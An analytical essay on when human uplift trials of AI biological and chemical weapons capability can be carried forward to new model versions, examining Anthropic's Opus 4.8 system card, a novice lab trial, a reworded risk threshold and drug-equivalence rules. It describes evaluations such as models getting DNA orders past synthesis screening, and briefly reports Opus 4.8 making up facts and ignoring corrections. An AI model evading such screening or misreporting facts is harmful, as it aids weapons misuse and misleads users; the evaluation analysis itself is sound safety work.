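# When Human Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Be Carried Over to a New Model Version

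## Human tests of dangerous capability and the pace of new models

Companies that build large AI models test them for capabilities that could help someone do serious harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons or in cyberattacks. Most of these tests are automated evaluations, in which software gives the model questions or tasks and scores the answers. These evaluations can't show whether a model would help a beginner complete weeks of laboratory work, because that depends on the beginner as well as the model. To find out, researchers have to recruit beginners, give half of them the model and compare how far each half gets. Such a study takes months, but new versions now appear every few weeks. Developers therefore release models without running the human study on them, and argue that the result from an earlier model still holds.

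Developers usually use the result to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which they have said they will need stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, gives a typical example: a model that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold concerns what people can do with the model, but automated evaluations test only the model. According to the Forum, developers can compare two models on benchmarks (standard sets of automated questions) within days, but the scores often connect only indirectly to real-world risk.

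### What each kind of human test measures

A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The control arm, which works without the model, keeps the tools anyone would have anyway, normally a web browser and a search engine, because the concern is what the model adds to them. The endpoint is the outcome that decides the trial, such as the share of participants who finish the task. A careful team fixes the endpoint before the first session so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards.

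Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reporting the result as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 2 means performance doubled. If nobody in the control arm succeeds but someone with the model does, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. They also ask for a third arm in which the model works alone, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether people worked with the model or just copied its answer.

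In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model and judge how much it would help someone cause harm. Unlike a fixed set of questions, this lets an expert follow up a promising answer or notice a single wrong step that would make a plan fail. However, the experts judge how much the model would help without measuring it. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it, and that red teams rarely check what the same user could have done with ordinary web search.

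A human baseline is the score that people get, without the model, on a test that the model also takes. The Forum cites virology troubleshooting questions on which developers compare a model with medical professionals, and it describes expert-level performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice using the model scores well below that threshold, the developer can take that as evidence that the barrier remains. The baseline depends on how long the professionals had, whether they could look things up, what incentive they had to score well and how expert they were. It can be reused for the next model as long as the test remains valid, because it describes only people and a test, whereas an uplift result or a red team's verdict describes a particular model used by particular people.

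### One trial from recruitment to result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Of the 153 people they enrolled, about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so the "novices" were new to laboratory work but not always to biology. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the control arm.

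The study held 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Staff gave safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The control arm had access to the open web with AI tools blocked. The model arm had the same access plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally screen out dangerous requests. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them across arms so the staff who scored them could not tell which arm a sample came from.

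Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of the three middle tasks, the core sequence, as their primary endpoint. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The models therefore made no detectable difference on this endpoint.

This result offers only limited reassurance, because so few participants finished in either arm that the comparison carries little information and the confidence interval is wide. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and forecasters had guessed 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

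Unlike the headline result, the partial results favor the model arm. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model arm reached the step. They then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the range that, given the model's assumptions, holds the true value with 95% probability) from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slightly lower chance of success and more than double the chance. A modest benefit is the best single reading, but the team chose this analysis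 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a registered endpoint with enough finishers would have had.

In judging whether the result carries over to a newer model, the reasons for the poor showing matter at least as much as the numbers. Some were model errors. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents, mistakes a later model could avoid. Other reasons had to do with the participants or the work. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some bench skills are easier to watch than to read about, and 40% of the model arm never uploaded an image. A better model would not obviously reduce the reliance on YouTube, but practice and better interfaces might lead more participants to upload images. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate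 of worst-case risk from frontier models.

The reference model is the last model on which a human study was run, and a successor is any later model to which someone wants to apply the result. In this trial, the reference is a changing mix of models. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, and GPT-5 was added on 7 August, with about two weeks left, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five days. The trial therefore gives no separate result even for GPT-5, which participants did use.

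### What came out in the meantime

Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. The table counts models from the same three companies, up to 18 November 2026.

| Period | Length | New models (minimum count) |
|---|---|---|
| First to last session | 8 weeks | 2: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Last session to publication | 180 days | 6: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 |
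| Publication to 18 November 2026 | 9 months | 13: Claude Sonnet 5; GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna; Claude Fable 5.1; Claude Haiku 5.5; Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon; Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

In the middle period, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) came out on 24 November and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, for GPT-5.2, on 11 December. Hong and colleagues cite three of the other four documents, which cover models that none of their participants had used.

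The releases since then cluster in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) is dated 30 June and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 3 September. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, according to a blog roundup, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

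The count of thirteen is conservative. It omits several models from the same months, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. It also omits GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are counted once; Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents them as the same model with different levels of safeguards.

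Even the cheaper members of a family among the thirteen can count as major, because a cheap new model can match an expensive older one. On OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, GPT-6 Luna at its higher effort settings equalled GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). A small model released today may well be more capable than the model in last year's trial.

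If a second team had held its first session on the day the paper appeared and taken the same 237 days to publish, its paper would have come out on 13 October 2026, forty days after the GPT-6 Astra system card. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the next day, though not OpenAI's interface for developers. The whole study would have taken longer than 237 days, since that figure leaves out planning, ethics approval and recruitment.

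Developers run faster trials before release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 2.5 for a trial of this task on Claude Opus 4. They also list a virology trial that Anthropic ran on successive Claude models.

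The two trials measured different things, so the ratio of 2.5 is not necessarily more alarming than Hong and colleagues' 5.2% against 6.6%. Participants in the laboratory trial had up to 156 hours at the bench and had to produce samples that passed a physical test. Those in the two-day trial had to write a document, which is much closer to what a language model does well. The short trial fits into a release schedule, but its groups are small and its endpoint is further from the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues think sample sizes are inadequate across the published uplift studies, including the developers' own.

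No one seriously proposes repeating the longer human studies for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that evaluation would stall if developers had to rerun full studies too often. The Forum calls realistic threat simulations, which include trials like Hong and colleagues', extremely resource intensive. It suggests running them periodically and then applying the estimated risk to representative models. This would make carrying results forward a matter of policy, but it leaves open how a developer would know that a new model is close enough to the one that people tested.

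### Point releases, fine-tuned variants and distilled models

Successors differ in how they descend from the reference model, and the descent affects what a developer can reasonably assume about them.

A point release is an updated version of a model, sold under the same family name and usually trained further. For example, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 as the latest model family in the GPT-5 series and published its safety information as an update to the GPT-5 system card. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.

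A fine-tuned variant is an existing model trained further on narrower data, such as computer code or scientific papers. The original developer can do this training, as can a customer with access to a fine-tuning service, or anyone if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

A distilled model is a model, usually smaller, that a developer trains to reproduce the outputs of another model, called its teacher. How closely it matches the teacher depends on which outputs it learned from and how well it learned them, so a human study of the teacher is only indirect evidence about the distilled model.

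Product names don't reliably show whether a human study of one product covers another. A study of Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards off would also cover Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic sells one model under both names. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different models despite sharing a name.

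## The argument for carrying a result forward, and the case of Claude Opus 4.8

A developer who wants to avoid repeating a human study on a new model has to argue that the older study still applies, because the product's name can't settle that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, contains such an argument. The company tested the model's biological capabilities only with automated evaluations and otherwise relied on human studies of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The argument has a general form that any developer could use, and setting out that form makes it easier to see where the Opus 4.8 case is strong and where it is weak.

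### The five premises

The argument takes a finding about the reference model and applies it to the successor. It needs five premises:

1. The human study was valid for the reference model.
2. The successor scores no higher than the reference model on automated evaluations.
3. Those evaluations track what people achieve with a model.
4. The users, the tools and the safeguards are the same as in the study.
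5. The capability threshold is the same as when the developer judged the reference model.

If all five premises hold, people will get no further with the successor than they did with the reference model, and the developer's verdict still applies. Each premise can fail separately, and what the developer loses depends on which one fails.

A result can be carried forward only if the original study was valid. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for instance, would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of finishing. A developer who read its main result as proof of no uplift would carry that mistake forward to every later model. Comparing models would not reveal the mistake, because such comparisons take the reference model's risk as given.

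If the successor scores higher, the reference model's result is no longer an upper bound for it. A successor seldom scores higher on every test or lower on every test, so the developer has to decide which tests count and how large a difference matters. Deciding this after seeing the scores makes the premise much easier to satisfy than it should be.

The argument assumes that automated evaluations track human achievement, but only closely enough to rank two models correctly by how much they help people. The scores don't have to predict how many novices would finish a task, which developers run human studies to find out because they don't trust automated scores for that purpose. Even the ranking can be wrong. Two models with equal scores on virology questions may differ in how clearly they explain a step, how often they confidently state a mistake, or how well they read a photograph of a failed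 experiment. One of them could then help a novice much more, despite the equal scores.

A change in users, tools or safeguards can invalidate a result even if the model stays the same. Users may get more out of the model with practice, with better software, or if the developer weakens safeguards that were on during the study.

If the threshold changes, the study's measurements still stand, but the verdict may have to change. If the threshold is raised, a verdict that the model fell short of the old one still holds, but the developer has to reconsider a verdict that the model reached it. The reverse is true if the threshold is lowered. If the new threshold covers a different kind of help, the developer has to reassess the study's results against it.

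### What a new version reopens

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes a rule that falls between repeating every test on a new model version and repeating none. Under this rule, an update reopens only those links of an inference whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. The paper examines how evaluators join separate results into one long argument, for instance from a benchmark score to the quality of a law firm's memos. Reynolds calls an inference projectible if the evidence justifies extending it from observed cases to unobserved ones. To check this, an evaluator describes each result by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two results can be joined only if these details match where the results meet, or if separate evidence connects them.

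Under this rule, a developer with a new model could keep much of an uplift trial. The tasks, the grading rubric and the rules for recruiting participants don't depend on the model. The control arm's results could also be reused, as long as new participants would resemble the old ones and ordinary web search hasn't become more helpful. But the developer most wants to reuse the model arm's results, which do depend on the model, and Reynolds holds that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the build changes materially.

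Matching details aren't enough either. Reynolds's central point is that two well-supported links don't automatically make a well-supported chain. For an uplift study, let B be a model's benchmark score, D the quality of the advice it gives and Z what the user achieves. Then, adding up over every level of D:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

At best, the developer has benchmark evidence about how scores relate to advice quality, P(D | B), and a human study of how advice quality relates to what users achieve, P(Z | D). But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), which is what users achieve given both the quality of the advice and the score of the model that gave it. The developer can safely substitute P(Z | D) only if advice of a given quality leads to the same results whichever model gives it.

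Reynolds shows how this can go wrong with a constructed legal example. Suppose lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from several systems. The low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer catches, and the high-scoring ones mostly leave out a relevant case, which reviewers tend to miss. Both component studies are accurate, but combining them overestimates what review achieves for the high-scoring systems. A novice in a laboratory is in much the same position as the lawyer. If a newer model makes fewer but subtler mistakes, its users may gain less than the scores suggest, and if its answers mark what is uncertain, they may gain more. Because the example is constructed, it doesn't show how often the problem arises with real models.

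### Four claims a developer might be making

A developer who reports that an earlier result "still holds" could be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | What it can carry forward |
|---|---|---|
| Same capability | The successor is neither better nor worse than the reference model | Any finding, reassuring or alarming |
| Upper bound | The successor is no better, and may be worse | A reassuring finding |
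| Difference too small to matter | The successor may be better, but by less than an equivalence margin fixed in advance | A reassuring finding, if the reference model was further below the threshold than the margin |
| Precaution | Nothing about the successor's capability | The safeguards that an alarming finding called for |

The upper-bound claim suits a model that is weaker than one people have already tested, since the developer needn't show how much weaker. It can't show that an alarming finding still holds, because the weaker model may have dropped below the threshold. The claim that a difference is too small to matter suits a slightly better successor, but it needs a margin, because without one it just means that the developer isn't worried. Even with a margin, the developer has to know roughly how far below the threshold the reference model was, since a successor could cross it with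 only a small improvement if the reference model was close.

A developer can keep safeguards as a precaution without any evidence about the successor. This is reasonable because wrongly carrying forward an alarming finding does much less harm than wrongly carrying forward a reassuring one. Let p be the chance that the successor is over the threshold, H the expected harm from releasing such a model with weak safeguards, and S the loss from safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Carrying a reassuring finding forward has an expected loss of p × H, and carrying an alarming one forward has an expected loss of (1 − p) × S. The two are equal when p = S / (S + H). If H were a thousand times S, the developer should rely on the reassuring finding only when p is below about 0.1%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and H has to allow for the fact that most users of a dangerous model would never misuse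 it. But for weapons that could start a pandemic, it is hard to see how the ratio could be small.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives an idea of what is at stake in a false reassurance or a false alarm. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the company plans classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, bounties for finding ways around them, and security against theft of the model. For a model that could help create novel weapons, it plans to extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection. After a false reassurance, these protections would be missing, and nobody would have much reason to check again until something went wrong. A false alarm would lead to refusals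 for biologists with legitimate questions, but the developer could end these once a new study showed the model lacked the capability.

Precaution also weakens the incentive to measure what a model can do. Anthropic explains that because it already applies protections against known weapons by default to new models at the public frontier, it has focused on improving its tests for novel weapons rather than known ones. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means the developer knows less about how much dangerous capability those protections have to contain.

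### The scores behind the Opus 4.8 decision

Opus 4.8 is an upgrade of Opus 4.7, and Anthropic describes it as its most capable model on general release. Anthropic had already conducted expert red teaming and two uplift trials on Mythos Preview, which is a different and stronger model rather than an earlier version of Opus 4.8. The company therefore argued from a stronger model to a weaker one, which requires only an upper bound on the weaker model's capabilities. This is close to the most favourable case for carrying a result forward.

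The argument matters little for known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold, but it calls the results consistent with significant uplift and applies strong safeguards as a precaution. For novel weapons, Anthropic repeats its verdict on Mythos Preview: limited uplift for people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, with uncertainty about how much the model might speed up those who could. This reassuring verdict rests on human studies of another model. Anthropic says it ran no expert sessions or uplift trials on Opus 4.8 because the model doesn't push the frontier of capability beyond Mythos Preview. The table gives the main automated scores.

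| Evaluation | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| First long virology task, end to end | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task, end to end | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DNA-screening test, successes out of ten | 7 | 0 |
| RNA task: best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA task: prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA task: prediction, top sequences (new metric) | −0.029 | 0.214 |
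| Gene-therapy virus task, reasoning only | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Mythos Preview clearly outscored Opus 4.8 on the virology questions, but both models scored more than twice the expert average of 0.221. The test therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos Preview, but gives no separate reason to think Opus 4.8 is safe. On the long tasks, the gaps are only 0.04 and 0.05. Anthropic treats an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable. Only Mythos Preview exceeded that on the first task, and both models did on the second. Anthropic's table of scores has no error bars, so readers can't tell whether differences this small would appear again in a second run. Mythos Preview's lead is at least consistent, since it also scored higher on the other four versions of the gene-therapy task.

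Anthropic doesn't argue separately that these scores track what people could do with the models. It acknowledges that how measured uplift translates into real-world risk depends on factors that are hard to quantify, such as tacit laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of getting materials. It is supporting longer studies of these factors.

### The tests on which Opus 4.8 scored higher

An upper-bound claim is most open to doubt where the successor scores higher, which happened twice in Anthropic's risk evaluations. One case was a test of whether a model can get DNA orders past the screening that gene-synthesis companies run. Opus 4.8 succeeded in seven cases out of ten and Mythos Preview in none. Anthropic believes the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and adds that it doesn't use this test to decide about thresholds. The explanation is plausible,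 since Mythos Preview scored higher on two of the test's five criteria and lower on only one. But if the script scored Mythos Preview wrongly, its correct score is unknown, and the test can't show that Opus 4.8 is no better. Correcting the script and rescoring the old answers might have settled the matter with little work.

The other higher score came from a task that Anthropic runs with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. A model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how well unseen sequences will work and then designs new ones. Across all the test sequences, Opus 4.8's predictions were slightly more accurate than Mythos Preview's and better than the 90th percentile of people Dyno had tested. Anthropic argues that anyone using such predictions would make only the highest-ranked sequences, so accuracy on those matters more than overall accuracy. It added a metric for the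 top 5% of sequences, and Opus 4.8 did much worse on it than Mythos Preview.

The reasoning makes scientific sense. A model that ranks mediocre sequences correctly but can't pick out the best ones isn't much use to a designer, and Opus 4.8's own designs were also worse on the original measure. But the timing weakens the argument. Anthropic hadn't reported the metric in earlier system cards, has no human baseline for it, and presents it as an answer to the higher score. A reader can't know whether the company would have added the metric if that score had been lower.

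Anthropic's judgement that neither result indicates a material increase in uplift is in effect a claim that the difference is too small to matter. It would have been better to fix a margin in advance, stating the largest difference that would not matter, but Anthropic did not set one. The gap on the original prediction metric was 0.018, with eight attempts per model, and would probably have fallen within any reasonable margin.

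Anthropic also cites nine general life-science tests, which focus on skills useful in basic research and drug development:

| Life-science test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioinformatics workflows | 87.7 | 88.1 | −0.4 |
| Data puzzles that human experts solved | 80.4 | 82.6 | −2.2 |
| Data puzzles that human experts didn't solve | 40.0 | 29.6 | +10.4 |
| Spatial gene-expression analysis | 53.3 | 53.8 | −0.5 |
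| Single-cell analysis | 58.2 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| Structural biology | 79.0 | 81.6 | −2.6 |
| Effects of protein mutations | 39.6 | 43.1 | −3.5 |
| Organic chemistry | 86.2 | 86.5 | −0.3 |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 59.6 | 69.6 | −10.0 |

Anthropic's summary accurately says that Opus 4.8 is ahead on one test, level on another and slightly to moderately behind on seven, but the largest of the nine differences is in Opus 4.8's favour. That difference is on problems that human experts couldn't solve, a test that seems closer than most of the others to a threshold about replacing scarce experts. The problems have known answers, so solving them doesn't require the open-ended judgement that a weapons programme would need. Still, Anthropic gives reasons for discounting the two higher scores on its risk evaluations, whereas in weighing the risk it mentions this result only as part of the count. Opus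 4.8 was also ahead on a separate set of questions about finding evidence in patents (68.8% against 64.3%).

Reynolds recommends reporting the average size of the changes alongside the average change, because gains and losses can cancel. Across these nine tests, Opus 4.8 is 1.0 point lower on average, but the average gap is 3.3 points regardless of direction. These averages are rough because they treat all nine tests as if they shared a scale. The two models seem to have somewhat different strengths, so a simple ranking is less useful as a ceiling on what people could do with either.

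### Chemical weapons and AI research

The argument is weaker for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Anthropic did not red-team Opus 4.8 for chemical weapons and treats the risk as no greater than what experts found with Mythos Preview. Those experts found that Mythos Preview was good at pulling together the literature, which would save an attacker time, but that it made occasional errors and reasoned sloppily in ways that would make a plan fail. The evidence that Opus 4.8 is no more dangerous consists of the biological evaluations and the organic chemistry test, on which the two models scored almost the same.

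That chemistry test covers skills such as predicting structures and planning syntheses, so it shows little about sloppiness, and Mythos Preview's sloppiness was the reassuring part of the experts' findings. Opus 4.8 may well be less sloppy. Anthropic says it is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. That may not hold for chemistry, and Anthropic also lists cases from internal use in which Opus 4.8 made up facts or ignored corrections. But a model that catches more of its own mistakes could match Mythos Preview on every chemistry question and still be more help to someone following its instructions.

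In the same document, Anthropic also carried forward its finding that its models can't yet automate AI research. It states that its conclusions about Mythos Preview "carry over directly" because Opus 4.8 lies between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on an index of general capability. Anthropic didn't repeat its internal staff survey, but it did draw on a sample of about 5,600 sessions with the final model and publish examples where the model fell short of a competent human researcher. People had flagged these failures by hand, so the examples can't show how often the model succeeded. They are still direct evidence of how Opus 4.8 performs with real users, and they took little effort to gather. Anthropic reports nothing comparable for biology.

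### The reworded threshold

Two days before the system card came out, Anthropic changed the definition of the novel-weapons threshold. Under version 3.1 of the policy, in force when the company assessed Mythos Preview, the threshold covered AI systems that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, covers systems that can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do from start to finish what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic kept this wording in the July version.

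In the system card, Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant and believes that its earlier arguments for clearing models would also work under the new wording. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy versions, says instead that the update "revises" the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks "revision" is the honest word. He thinks the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, which weakens the policy, because help that cannot replace a top specialist no longer counts. He doubts that such a specialist is the only bottleneck and presumes that a well-funded state programme would have a chance with second-tier virologists. If Opus 4.8 had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, he would want Anthropic to say so, though he doesn't believe that it had.

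Mowshowitz is right about the kind of help, but the new threshold isn't harder to cross in every respect. The old wording required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas a footnote to the new one requires only consequences comparable to COVID-19's or worse. The new wording also describes a better-funded team, which may need less help from the model. In principle, a model could cross the new threshold without crossing the old one.

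The rewording probably changes little for Opus 4.8. Anthropic cleared Mythos Preview under the old wording, so if Opus 4.8 is no more capable, it also falls short of the old threshold. In that case it probably falls short of the new one too, because Anthropic cleared Mythos Preview by citing that model's limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. These limits count at least as strongly against replacing a leading specialist as against giving significant help.

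The change matters more for stronger models. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it hadn't crossed the novel-weapons threshold. That judgment would have been harder to defend under the old wording, which referred to significant help, unless Anthropic could show that the damage would stay below the old level.

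### Objections to skipping the human tests

Mowshowitz doesn't like Anthropic's using a stronger model as a reason to skip manual testing, because he thinks a company needs to keep in practice. He accepts the decision here because he sees enough evidence that Opus 4.8 doesn't add substantially to the risk in a world that will soon also have Mythos. He worries more about double counting. A developer could hold back a model because it is too dangerous, then release a slightly weaker one without extra precautions because the first one was more dangerous. He doesn't think this happened with Opus 4.8, since he understands that Anthropic judged Mythos acceptable except in cyber.

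Even without double counting, an upper bound is only as reassuring as the original verdict on the reference model, which may have been based on different assumptions about who would use the model. Anthropic made Opus 4.8 generally available, which it hadn't done with Mythos Preview. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps each user. Wider access doesn't change that figure, but it raises the chance that one of the users is dangerous. Anthropic allowed for wider access in its assessment of misaligned behaviour, where it considered two additional ways a generally available model could do harm, but it made no such adjustment when it carried over the verdict on novel weapons.

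Opus 4.8 soon took on a larger role. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it routed requests that triggered the model's cyber classifiers to Opus 4.8 instead, as Anthropic explains. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went the same way. Opus 4.8 was therefore answering biology questions that Anthropic considered too risky for Fable 5, although the company had released Opus 4.8 without running any uplift trials or expert sessions on it.

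## How drug regulators let a new version rely on earlier trials

Anthropic cleared Opus 4.8 by inferring from test scores what people could do with the model, and it decided for itself how much evidence that inference needed. Drug companies make the same kind of argument under published rules. They copy each other's medicines, change how they manufacture their own and sell them in new countries, and a full clinical trial of every version would take years. Regulators therefore let companies rely on an older version's trials if the new version meets certain conditions. Many of these conditions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry write common guidelines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues the ICH guidelines as guidance, which isn't legally binding.

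### Generic drugs and the 80% to 125% rule

A generic drug is a copy of another company's brand-name drug. Its maker doesn't need trials to show that the copy works because, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases New Guidance Documents*, it can rely entirely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. The maker must show that the copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent (bioequivalence). The maker of a product that differs more from the original can still rely on some of the earlier evidence, but must support the differences with new data.

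This works because most swallowed drugs act only after the blood has carried them to their target. If two tablets release the same molecule into the blood in the same amounts and at the same speed, they should have the same effects, so nobody has to measure the effects again.

The FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) recommends a study design for ordinary tablets that release their drug at once. At least 12 volunteers, usually healthy people, take a single dose of each product in random order, with a gap long enough for the first dose to clear. Staff take repeated blood samples and plot the drug's concentration against time. The area under this curve gives the total exposure, and its highest point gives the peak concentration, which depends on how much of the drug enters the blood and how quickly.

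For both measures, the analyst compares the products on a logarithmic scale and converts the average difference back into a ratio, R, of the copy to the original. The copy passes if the 90% confidence interval around R lies entirely between 80.00% and 125.00%. These limits are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, because 1/0.80 = 1.25, so the result doesn't depend on which product is the numerator. The rule is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

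In a simple study of this kind with n volunteers, the interval runs from

R × exp(−t × s × √(2/n)) to R × exp(+t × s × √(2/n))

where s is the standard deviation of the logged measure within one volunteer, and t is a multiplier from statistical tables that shrinks slightly as n grows. Suppose that the copy delivers 90% of the original's exposure and that s is 0.2. With 24 volunteers, the interval is 81.5% to 99.4%, and the copy passes. With 12 volunteers, it is 77.6% to 104.4%, and the copy fails. An ordinary test for a difference, at the 10% level, would give the opposite impression, since it would find a difference in the larger study and none in the smaller one. Under the equivalence rule, a company gains nothing from a study too small to find anything.

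The FDA also recommends testing under conditions likely to expose a difference. Companies should generally test the highest strength they plan to sell, and volunteers should usually fast beforehand, because food can make differences harder to detect. If a tablet has a complicated formulation that food might affect, the company should test it both with and without a meal. Analysts have to choose their statistical model in advance and can't drop a result just because it is extreme.

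### Biological products

Chemical sameness is too strict a condition for medicines such as antibodies, which are large, complicated molecules that manufacturers grow in living cells and that vary from batch to batch. Manufacturers also change their processes often, for example to increase production. The ICH guideline for such changes, which the FDA issued as *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), instead requires the old and new products to be "highly similar" in measurable properties such as structure, purity and biological activity. Existing knowledge must also be good enough to predict that any remaining differences won't make the product less safe or effective.

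Under Q5E, the manufacturer sets criteria for "highly similar" and then compares the products. If laboratory tests are enough to show that the products are highly similar, the manufacturer needs no new clinical study. If the products look similar but the tests are too crude to detect differences that matter, the manufacturer should consider better tests or a study in animals or people. If the tests find a difference and the manufacturer can't rule out harm, the FDA considers further laboratory measurements unlikely to help, and the manufacturer should consider going straight to animal or human studies. An AI developer with a benchmark result it can't interpret could be in the same position, because more benchmarks might not show whether the difference matters to a user.

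The FDA also warns that a manufacturer's routine batch tests are generally not enough to judge a process change, because they confirm known qualities and don't describe the product fully. Manufacturers should choose comparison tests that maximise the chance of finding a difference, and add new ones if the change could introduce something the old tests can't measure. They should also look for drift over a series of changes. A model developer has the same reason to compare each successor with the reference model as well as with the previous release. Five successive gains of 5% compound to nearly 28%, even if each looks too small to matter.

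A biosimilar is a company's copy of another company's biological product. For most biosimilars, regulators used to require a comparative efficacy study, a trial in patients to check that the copy worked as well as the original. In October 2025, the FDA proposed to drop this requirement in many cases. The FDA's reason, given in its notice of the draft, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), is that laboratory comparison is generally more sensitive to differences than an efficacy trial. At the usual dose, many patients may already respond about as well as they can, so a slightly weaker copy could do just as well in a trial, but a laboratory test of how strongly the protein binds to its target could still detect the difference.

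The law firm Wiley lists the proposal's conditions in *FDA Seeks to Accelerate Biosimilar Development by Easing Data Requirements*. Both products must be highly pure and suitable for detailed laboratory analysis. Scientists must understand how the measured properties relate to efficacy. Comparing blood levels of the two products in people must also be feasible and clinically relevant.

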